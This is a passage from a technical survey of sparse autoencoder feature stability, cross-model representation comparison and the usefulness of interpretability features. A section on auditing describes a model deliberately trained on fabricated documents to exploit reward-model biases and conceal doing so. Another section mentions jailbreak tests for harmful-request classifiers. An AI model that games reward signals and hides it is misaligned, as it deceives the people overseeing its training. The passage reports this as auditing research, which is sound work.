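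Li applied the test to 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. In layer 6 of the image model DINOv2, 12% of the pairs passed. In layer 11 of another model, SigLIP, 41% passed, and in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size, 70% passed. The figures depend somewhat on Li's choice of bound. With a bound of 0.5, the lowest pass rate would have been 16% and the highest 75%.

Chance doesn't explain the passes. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li reassigned the partners at random within the trained SAEs. In SAEs trained on random data with the same correlations as the real activations, only one of 5,120 pairs passed.

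The usual cut-off of 0.7 also accepts many pairs that fail the test. Every pair that passed in the three settings had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition in layer 6 of DINOv2 failed. A rule that Li had fitted beforehand, which required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96, predicted the results better.

The layer error predicted them even better, with only 23 to 34 wrong predictions among the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It also takes much less computation, because it doesn't require running the later layers. But it can't entirely replace the output test. On images that Li had not used before, one pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, evidently because the later layers had magnified a small difference.

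### Why the figures disagree

The reported figures range from 2% to more than 80%, but they answer different questions:

| Study | What it compared | Condition for a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two seeds, 131,072 features, Llama 3 8B | Encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, same partner | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Two seeds, 32,768 features, Pythia-160M | Same as above | 42% |
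| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million and 500 million activations, Gemma-2-2B | Same as above | 29% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 seeds, 16,384 features, GPT-2 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 features and five larger dictionaries, text embeddings | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in all five | About 70% |
| Peng and colleagues | Different training texts, 16,384 features, text embeddings | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 26–59% |
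| Li | Five seeds, 3,072 or 6,144 features, image models | Nearly the same effect on the output | 12–70% |

The higher figures for directions come from rules that ignore the encoder. Paulo and Belrose changed one setting at a time and found that two runs had a smaller share of features in common when the SAEs had larger dictionaries or more active features, and a larger share when they were trained for longer. Gerasimov and colleagues also found less stability with more active features. As the number of active features rose from 32 to 80, the unstable share of the dictionary grew from 5% to 12%.

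Stability depends heavily on the type of SAE. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the features in ordinary ReLU SAEs were unstable, compared with about 10% in TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features. However, the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). JumpReLU SAEs fell between the two in stability and reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs.

Agreement between runs also depends on the network. In networks trained to solve equations from physics, *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average cosine of only about 0.35 between matched features and describes the dictionaries as different but equally valid. Equally good reconstruction would not be enough to establish that they are equally valid, as the experiments with planted features showed.

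### One set, many sets or shared subspaces

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. This is well supported for single SAEs. None of these studies found a design that returned the same complete dictionary twice while reconstructing as well as the best alternatives. A correct list could still exist, with each run recovering a different part of it. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

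The idea that SAEs partly recover a fixed set of features explains why the same features keep coming back and tend to be common ones. It can also explain why runs with larger dictionaries share a smaller percentage of their features. Once an SAE has learned the common features, it fills the rest of its dictionary with rare ones, which may differ between runs. The number of shared features can then rise while the percentage falls. In Paulo and Belrose's results, runs shared about 14,000 features (42% of 32,768) at the smaller size and about 39,000 (30% of 131,072) at the larger, although these SAEs were for different models.

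Other results are harder to fit into this account. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion activations, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% instead of falling to zero. Allowing more active features made SAEs less stable, while Peng and colleagues expect that many existing SAEs would improve if they allowed more. Both could be right if the correct number of active features for that layer of GPT-2 is below 32. But the reconstructions kept improving well beyond that number, so the additional features captured something.

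On the third view, the runs share a set of subspaces, and the axes within them are arbitrary. This would explain the 8% plateau, because more data wouldn't determine which axes a run picks. Li's experiments suggest a limit to this explanation, at least for image models. If a feature's counterpart were spread over several features of the second SAE, a weighted sum of their contributions should be able to replace the original feature. Li fitted such sums using all the features of the second SAE, but at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 low-cosine pairs in each setting passed the output test. Two SAEs can span the same space even when no fixed set of weights converts one's feature activations into the other's.

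The evidence seems to best fit a core of features that nearly every run finds, plus a remainder that may include rare features, arbitrary axes and failures of training. One way to separate these would be to increase both the dictionary size and the number of active features on a single layer of a language model, using many seeds at each setting. The unstable features should gradually become stable if they are rare features, but not if they are arbitrary axes.

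### Consistency as a standard

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should measure agreement between runs whenever they evaluate an SAE. If features change with the seed, researchers can't replicate a finding about one of them by training a new SAE, and they have to label the new features from scratch. Researchers who remove or amplify a feature also often assume that it belongs to the network and would appear in another run.

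Song and colleagues' measure pairs the features from two runs with the Hungarian algorithm and averages the absolute values of their cosine similarities. In a small artificial test with 16 planted features, this average closely followed how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions. TopK SAEs with the correct settings reached about 0.97. On activations from language models, TopK SAEs reached 0.80, which Song and colleagues present as evidence that high consistency is achievable.

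An average of 0.80 is possible even when many features are unstable. If three-quarters of the features had counterparts with a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had only 0.35, the average would be exactly 0.80. The artificial test may also make TopK look better than it is. TopK recovered the planted features much better than ordinary ReLU SAEs did (0.97 against 0.63), but the ReLU SAEs were more stable in GPT-2. In the artificial test the researchers knew how many features there were and how many were active at once, which they have to guess for a real network.

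Some methods raise consistency directly. Jedryszek and Crook penalized the size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs for a small Pythia model, this raised the proportion of working features that were strictly shared from under 2% to about 35%, partly by eliminating most of the dictionary. With 40 features active at a time, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so the number of shared features rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Steering succeeded in 13% of trials, up from 6%, but this comparison excluded more than a third of the sampled surviving features because they had no valid description. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size, and that a smaller SAE without the penalty might do nearly as well.

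Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE and had more stable features. However, the method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

Consistency can't be the only standard, because two SAEs can match without learning anything. If their decoder directions stayed fixed at the same random values, their average cosine similarity would be 1. Runs can also repeat the same errors. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so a feature for words starting with S except "short" could reappear in run after run.

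## Whether different networks share features

Two SAEs trained on one network describe the same activations, so researchers can compare their directions entry by entry, but separately trained networks have no common axes. Suppose a layer in one network represents French text along (1, 0) and tennis along (0, 1), while a layer in another uses (0, 1) for French and (−1, 0) for tennis. The second representation is the first rotated by 90 degrees, yet the two directions for French have a cosine similarity of 0. If the layers have different numbers of neurons, we can't calculate the cosine.

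Researchers compare networks by giving them the same inputs and measuring how they respond. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li and colleagues correlated the activity of neurons in image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. Some neurons had close counterparts in another network, and others had none. A network without a matching neuron may still contain the same information. For example, it could represent that information along axes rotated 45 degrees from the first network's, so that none of its neurons exactly matches one in the first.

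### Comparing whole layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, compares pairs of inputs instead of pairs of neurons. If two passages have a large dot product in one network, CKA checks whether they also have a large one in the other. Turning the axes leaves every dot product unchanged, so a turned copy of a layer gets the maximum score of 1. The linear version is

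CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y are matrices of the two networks' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Two unrelated layers can get a high similarity score by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance score rises with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. For two layers of independent random numbers and 1,024 inputs, centered kernel alignment (CKA) is about 0.5 when each layer has 1,024 neurons and about 0.9 when each has 8,192. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so their highest score is more likely to be high by chance.

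To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its activations no longer correspond to the other's, and repeat the whole procedure many times. They take a high score from these shuffled runs as a threshold and treat it as the new zero. If the real score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the calibrated score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

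In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some are trained on text and others on images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. One of their tests used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found its 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. The lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

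Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For the overlap of neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose the weaker hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement is not only local. For each network, they join all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then count the links that two networks' trees have in common. After calibration, this overlap also rises with capability, but it weakens when the lengths of the links have to match too. The result is weaker evidence of global agreement than it sounds, because such a tree always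 links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local.

A more serious problem is that the test collections are small. Among 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour may be another kind of vehicle because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same queries but searched for neighbours among 15 million images and captions. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so a larger search does not eliminate agreement in general. Agreement between images and text held steady when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest 10 items. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

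Short captions might explain this, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. On a measure that correlates the distances between all pairs of photographs, agreement between vision and language models was 51 to 58% of that between vision models. Within single categories it was 77 to 85%, which is some evidence against the idea that the disagreement is mostly about fine detail.

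Layers with similar representations also do not necessarily perform similar functions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that their representations were most alike on the problems where reasoning failed.

### One dictionary for several networks

Measures of whole layers do not show which features two networks share. One way to find out is to train an SAE on each network and pair the features whose activity on the same inputs is most strongly correlated. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models with one to two billion weights. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers first cut the text into stretches that ended at the same place for every model. For each matched feature, they listed the 50 places where it was most active in each model. The median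 number of places common to all four lists was 13.5, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance. Differences between the networks can't explain the whole shortfall from 50, because SAEs trained on the same network also differ.

The alternative is to train one dictionary on all the networks at once. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) gave each of three vision models its own encoder and decoder but a common list of features. At each step, they encoded an activation from one randomly chosen model and trained the dictionary to rebuild the activations of all three from the resulting feature strengths. The features explained 59 to 77% of the variance in the activations of the model they were encoded from, and 25 to 45% in those of another model.

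This training rewards features that help every model, so it aligns features across models by construction. Only 23 to 38% of the universal features had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to one in an SAE trained on the same model alone. The figure for random directions was zero. The unmatched features may be shared concepts that the separate SAEs missed, or mixtures that joint training favoured because they lowered the total error.

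Ognev and colleagues' own method also trains a common dictionary. It explained 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs, and the median overlap rose from 13.5 to 31.5 of 50 places. In an earlier version with less data, the overlap fell from 20 to 10 without the part of the loss that trains one model's features to reconstruct another's activations, so much of the agreement came from the training objective.

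They then froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and decoder for a new model. The new model's features overlapped with the others' about as much as if it had been included from the start. The new encoder still learned from features the original models selected, so this test is not fully independent either. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result, in which an SAE trained on four families of language model reconstructed a fifth model's activations without retraining. That study measured the error after translating the activations into a shared space, so it doesn't include any information lost in that step.

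Some agreement would arise even without similar learning, because all the models process the same text and even a network with random weights preserves the identity of each word. Fewer than 2% of the features in Ognev and colleagues' dictionary detect a single token, so this can't explain all of the agreement. Attaching a random network to the frozen dictionary would show how much of the agreement it explains. The features' roles matched less well between models than their activity did. Scores for how strongly each feature reflects the input and affects the output had average correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48 between models.

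### False differences

Joint training can also produce spurious differences between models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which researchers often use to find what changes when a base model becomes a chat model. Each feature has one strength, shared by both models, and a separate decoder direction for each model. If the direction is long for the chat model and its length is close to zero for the base model, the feature seems exclusive to the chat model.

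Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways this can go wrong. The first comes from shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 3 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, and the penalty λ is 1. If the crosscoder gives the base model a contribution of b, that part of the loss is (0.4 − b)² + b, which is lowest at b = 0. The concept then looks exclusive to the chat model although both models have it. Second, the crosscoder can represent one shared concept with two exclusive features, because the penalty is the same as for a single shared feature.

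To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues checked how well each apparently exclusive feature could help explain the base model's activations. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model failed the check. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided the problem because it limits how many features can be active, which discourages using two features where one would do.

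There is also a bias in the opposite direction, toward shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, point out that a shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so training tends to favor shared features when the dictionary is too small to hold every feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved some features for each model. On artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model, but usually produced more false positives.

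They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, whose designs differ. To check whether the reserved features were exclusive to one model, they fitted a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, translated each feature's direction, and steered both models. If the two responded alike, the feature was probably not exclusive. The reserved features did better on this check than those from an ordinary crosscoder. One of them, in Qwen, controlled censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. A failed translation doesn't prove that a feature is exclusive, because the linear map may be inaccurate.

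*ChronoLens* (2026) compares conditions (languages and historical periods) instead of networks. As a control, it trains a second crosscoder on data with the conditions mixed at random, and requires the crosscoder trained on unmixed data to find at least twice as many condition-specific features. A similar control would be useful for comparing networks.

### Convex regions

A reversible linear map keeps a convex region convex, so researchers can compare convexity between networks that have no common axes. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Lenka Tětková and colleagues (2023) linked each activation to its nearest neighbours, traced the shortest path between two members of a class, and counted how many activations along the path belonged to that class. They found approximately convex regions in networks for images, text, audio, human movement and medical scans.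 Further training on the labels generally made the regions more convex.

This would favour the categories under Gärdenfors's criterion, but some of the convexity is automatic. A linear output layer gives every class a convex region, even if the network was trained on an arbitrary class such as "legal text or marmalade". Any SAE feature that is active above a fixed threshold also has a convex active region. If two activations score 2 and 4 against the feature's encoder row, every activation between them scores between 2 and 4, so with a threshold of 1 the feature is active on all of them.

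A more informative test would use categories that the network was never trained to separate and compare them with arbitrary unions of the same size. If "legal text" formed a convex region in many such networks and "legal text or text about marmalade" did not, this would be some evidence that the networks treat legal texts as alike.

### Why networks might agree

Many networks may learn the same category because the category is natural, or because the networks were trained on the same data, have the same architecture, or learned from labels and captions that people wrote.

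*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test of the role of data. The researchers generated two artificial languages with different vocabularies and low-level rules but the same abstract rules, and trained a separate network on each. In the networks' middle layers, a sentence and its translation had similar neighbours, more so when the languages shared more rules. Overlapping text can't explain this similarity, though the two networks had the same architecture.

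The abstract rules were random, however. Each symbol stands for several random combinations of lower-level symbols, and these combinations have nothing in common except that they can appear in the same place. The networks still seem to have converged on these categories, because the categories help predict the next token. The categories are natural within the artificial language if projectibility alone is enough, but not if their members must also share other properties.

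There is less evidence about how architecture and labels affect sharing. Ognev and colleagues attached a model that uses a different form of attention in three-quarters of its processing blocks, and the common dictionary rebuilt its activations 97% as well as a separate SAE. Thasarathan and colleagues compared three vision transformers. DINOv2, the only one trained without labels or captions, shared the least. When one of its features was active, the same feature was active in the other two models 27% of the time, compared with 33% and 34% for the others. We would expect this if human labels produce some of the agreement, but the models also differed in other ways.

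None of these studies varies data, architecture and labels separately. An experiment that did could make the following comparisons:

| Possible source of agreement | Comparison | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Networks trained on data from unrelated sources | The feature appears in all of them |
| Architecture | Very different designs, along with untrained versions of each | The feature appears in every trained design and no untrained one |
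| Human labels | Networks trained without labels or captions, and others trained on arbitrary classes | The feature appears without labels, and the arbitrary classes appear only where people imposed them |

A feature that passed all three tests would still need to support predictions about things outside the training data. If every network had learned only from emeralds examined before t, their agreement could not show whether the feature stood for "green" or "grue".

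## Whether discovered features help with new tasks

Practical tasks can test whether a feature stands for a projectible category. If it does, a feature that an SAE learned from one body of text should support predictions about another. Most studies use a higher standard, which is whether the feature beats a simpler method. A feature that identifies legal text correctly in 95 of 100 new documents supports prediction well, even if it fails the higher standard because an ordinary classifier gets 98 right.

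### Classifying text with a few features

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) assembled the 113 classification tasks used in sae-probes, the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit. The tasks include telling whether a headline ran on the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. The researchers expected SAE features to help most when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features is less able to learn accidental patterns in the data.

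For each task, the researchers took the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on them. They compared these SAE classifiers with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, that used the activations of Gemma-2-9B directly. They then chose the method that did best on validation data for each task and scored it on separate test data, both with and without the SAE classifiers as options. With 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without the SAE option. Adding SAE classifiers did not help with fewer examples or unbalanced classes either. Validation data are unreliable when examples are mislabelled, so for that case the researchers compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic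 regression, and again found no advantage.

Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE features in 2024, on a single data set. They used each feature's highest strength in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. Switching to the highest strength raised the SAE classifiers' share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the rival classifiers still used only the last token. When the rivals also used a good method of combining tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues' own summary, describes a repeated pattern in which early gains disappeared when they found a strong baseline.

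One of their examples directly tests projectibility. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not activate at all on the French for "living room". The feature generalised to new English sentences but not to French. The mistake was in the description, since "the English phrase 'living room'" is a good category.

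### Recognising harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests to a chat model. They tested the classifiers on new data sets with new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safety training. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

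A linear classifier on the activations had an AUC of 0.999 on this test. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together fitted them and did well on new examples of the same kinds, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they thought a few meaningful features would be less prone to misleading cues. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

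The activations therefore contained a projectible direction for harmful intent, but no single SAE feature captured it as well. Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. The SAE may also have missed or blurred the relevant concepts, or represented misleading cues as clearly as the real ones. There is some evidence that it missed relevant information. A linear classifier trained on the SAE's reconstructions did almost as well as the original classifier on familiar kinds of request, but with the standard SAE its AUC on the new jailbreaks was 0.048 lower. The SAE evidently failed to reconstruct some of the information that helped the original classifier generalise.

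### Detecting and steering known concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on 500 concepts taken from published descriptions of SAE features. Language models wrote the training and test passages, including difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model under study answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring the concept into its answers. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction, and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

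3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. These are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (retraining through a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
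| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Much of the SAE's shortfall in detection came from picking features by their descriptions. When the researchers used labelled examples to pick the feature instead, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still only about as good as counting words, a method that does not use the model. Picking features this way did not improve steering.

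In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to improve steering with better labels. They matched SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They kept the best 50 matches. With the labels from several of the sites, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

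This comparison favours the SAE, because the SAE was tested on the concepts its features matched best, while the LoRA scores came from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the new labels were easier. But on the rating for including the concept, the features nearly matched prompting. The researchers had screened features for their effect on the output, but skipping this step made only a modest difference. In this study, a feature that detected a concept well often produced it too. AxBench may have found otherwise because it needed a feature for every concept on its list, even when the SAE had no good one.

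### What a failure shows

A low score could result from a problem with the SAE's dictionary, the choice of feature, its description, or the assumption that the task depends on the concept. Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing one at a time. Wu and colleagues, for example, kept the same SAE and changed how they chose the feature. Without such a comparison, the score shows only that this feature, chosen and labelled this way, was not the best tool for the task.

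A feature can fail to help with a new task even when the network has the concept, as the linear classifier for harmful requests demonstrates. It can also fail when the network uses the feature and the category is a natural one. For example, a feature for the English phrase "living room" may be natural and important to the model, yet useless for French.

Smith and colleagues don't treat any one negative result as decisive, but they argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. Their team lowered the priority of basic SAE research as a result. Positive results also need to be compared with a control, because partly random SAEs do nearly as well as trained ones at classifying text with a single feature.

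### Searching without a named concept

All these comparisons began with a concept and labelled examples of it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods need the concept in advance, whereas an SAE does not. SAEs might therefore be more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for.

One such task is to explain how two collections of text differ. A researcher can calculate each feature's average strength in both collections and read the descriptions of the features that differ most. Smith and colleagues did this with their harmful and harmless requests and found that one of the best features responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and other differences in format before running their main comparison, which probably helped the linear classifier too.

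Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find a similar flaw in a collection of human-written and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Another feature, for ungrammatical sentences, led them to suspect errors in a standard grammar data set. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels they checked. In both cases, they later showed that an ordinary classifier could have led them to the same hypothesis. In the first case, they ran the classifier on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found it was most active on punctuation. An SAE still has the advantage of representing several differences as separate features, often with descriptions already attached.

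Auditing a model is a harder search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers had trained it on fabricated documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover the cause of the model's odd habits. Its report had to establish that the model knew these were biases of reward models, so listing the habits was not enough.

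An SAE trained on general text did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the fabricated documents and failed with one trained without them. The successful SAE may have mainly helped the agents search the training data.

Agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) found the cause without access to the model's training data. The NLA was not trained on the fabricated documents, but it began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some of their content. Its output may therefore reflect that content as well as the activations. The layer also mattered, since the output of NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found.

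The same team also investigated a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence for their hypothesis, because it correctly predicted a fact about the training data, which is separate from the activations.

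### Teaching grandmasters new chess concepts

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that AlphaZero's activations predict many human chess concepts, but that test needs a list of concepts people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that were not on any list.

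Before choosing a move, AlphaZero compares possible continuations of the game. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and several it rejected, and searched for a direction v with few non-zero entries such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the activation for the preferred continuation, and z⁻ is the activation at the same step of a rejected one. Each direction is a candidate concept. Other positions where the same condition holds, called prototypes, serve as examples of it.

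The researchers then kept only the candidates that another network, the student, could learn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of this study, gives the details. The student was an earlier stage of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. As a control, they trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they show, this student improved much less on the concept's positions. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

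A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and extracted the main directions of variation from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

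Four top grandmasters tried to solve chess positions before and after studying AlphaZero's moves in examples of a concept. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In one example, most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the board, because they think a precise label would oversimplify it.

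The test does not need a label, because a learner can show a grasp of the concept by finding good moves in new positions, even if nobody can put the idea into words. By contrast, an automated interpretation score depends on a description, and AxBench starts from one. Including grandmasters also makes the test stronger, because a student network built like its teacher might learn patterns that people could not.

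But four people are a very small sample. If studying the examples had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. A before-and-after comparison also can't distinguish learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The novelty filter compares games, so it could count an idea as new when grandmasters already understand it but rarely get to play it.

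Being teachable doesn't show that a direction represents a single concept either. If the direction combined two unrelated chess ideas, a student could learn both from a mixed set of examples and do well on a mixed test. Training the student on one type of position and testing it on another would be a better check.

### Different tools for discovery and use

These results suggest using one tool to discover a concept and another to apply it. A team might read SAE features or NLA descriptions to find out what matters, then collect examples and train a classifier or write a prompt. Wu and colleagues say that supervised methods and SAEs can complement each other in this way. Similarly, in the chess study, researchers used the direction v to select examples, and the grandmasters learned from them.

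There is a strong case for using simpler tools once a concept is known. They performed better in most of the comparisons where labelled examples were available, and even Jørgensen and Hansen needed tagged posts to choose their SAE features. The case for using SAEs to discover concepts is weaker. An ordinary classifier could have exposed the same flaws in the data sets, and the useful tool in the audit was the NLA. An SAE may have no feature for a concept that is rare in its training text. An NLA can sometimes name such a concept, but its output also contains false statements, so someone has to check it.

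Detecting a concept and steering with it may require different methods. In AxBench, the linear classifier was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering.
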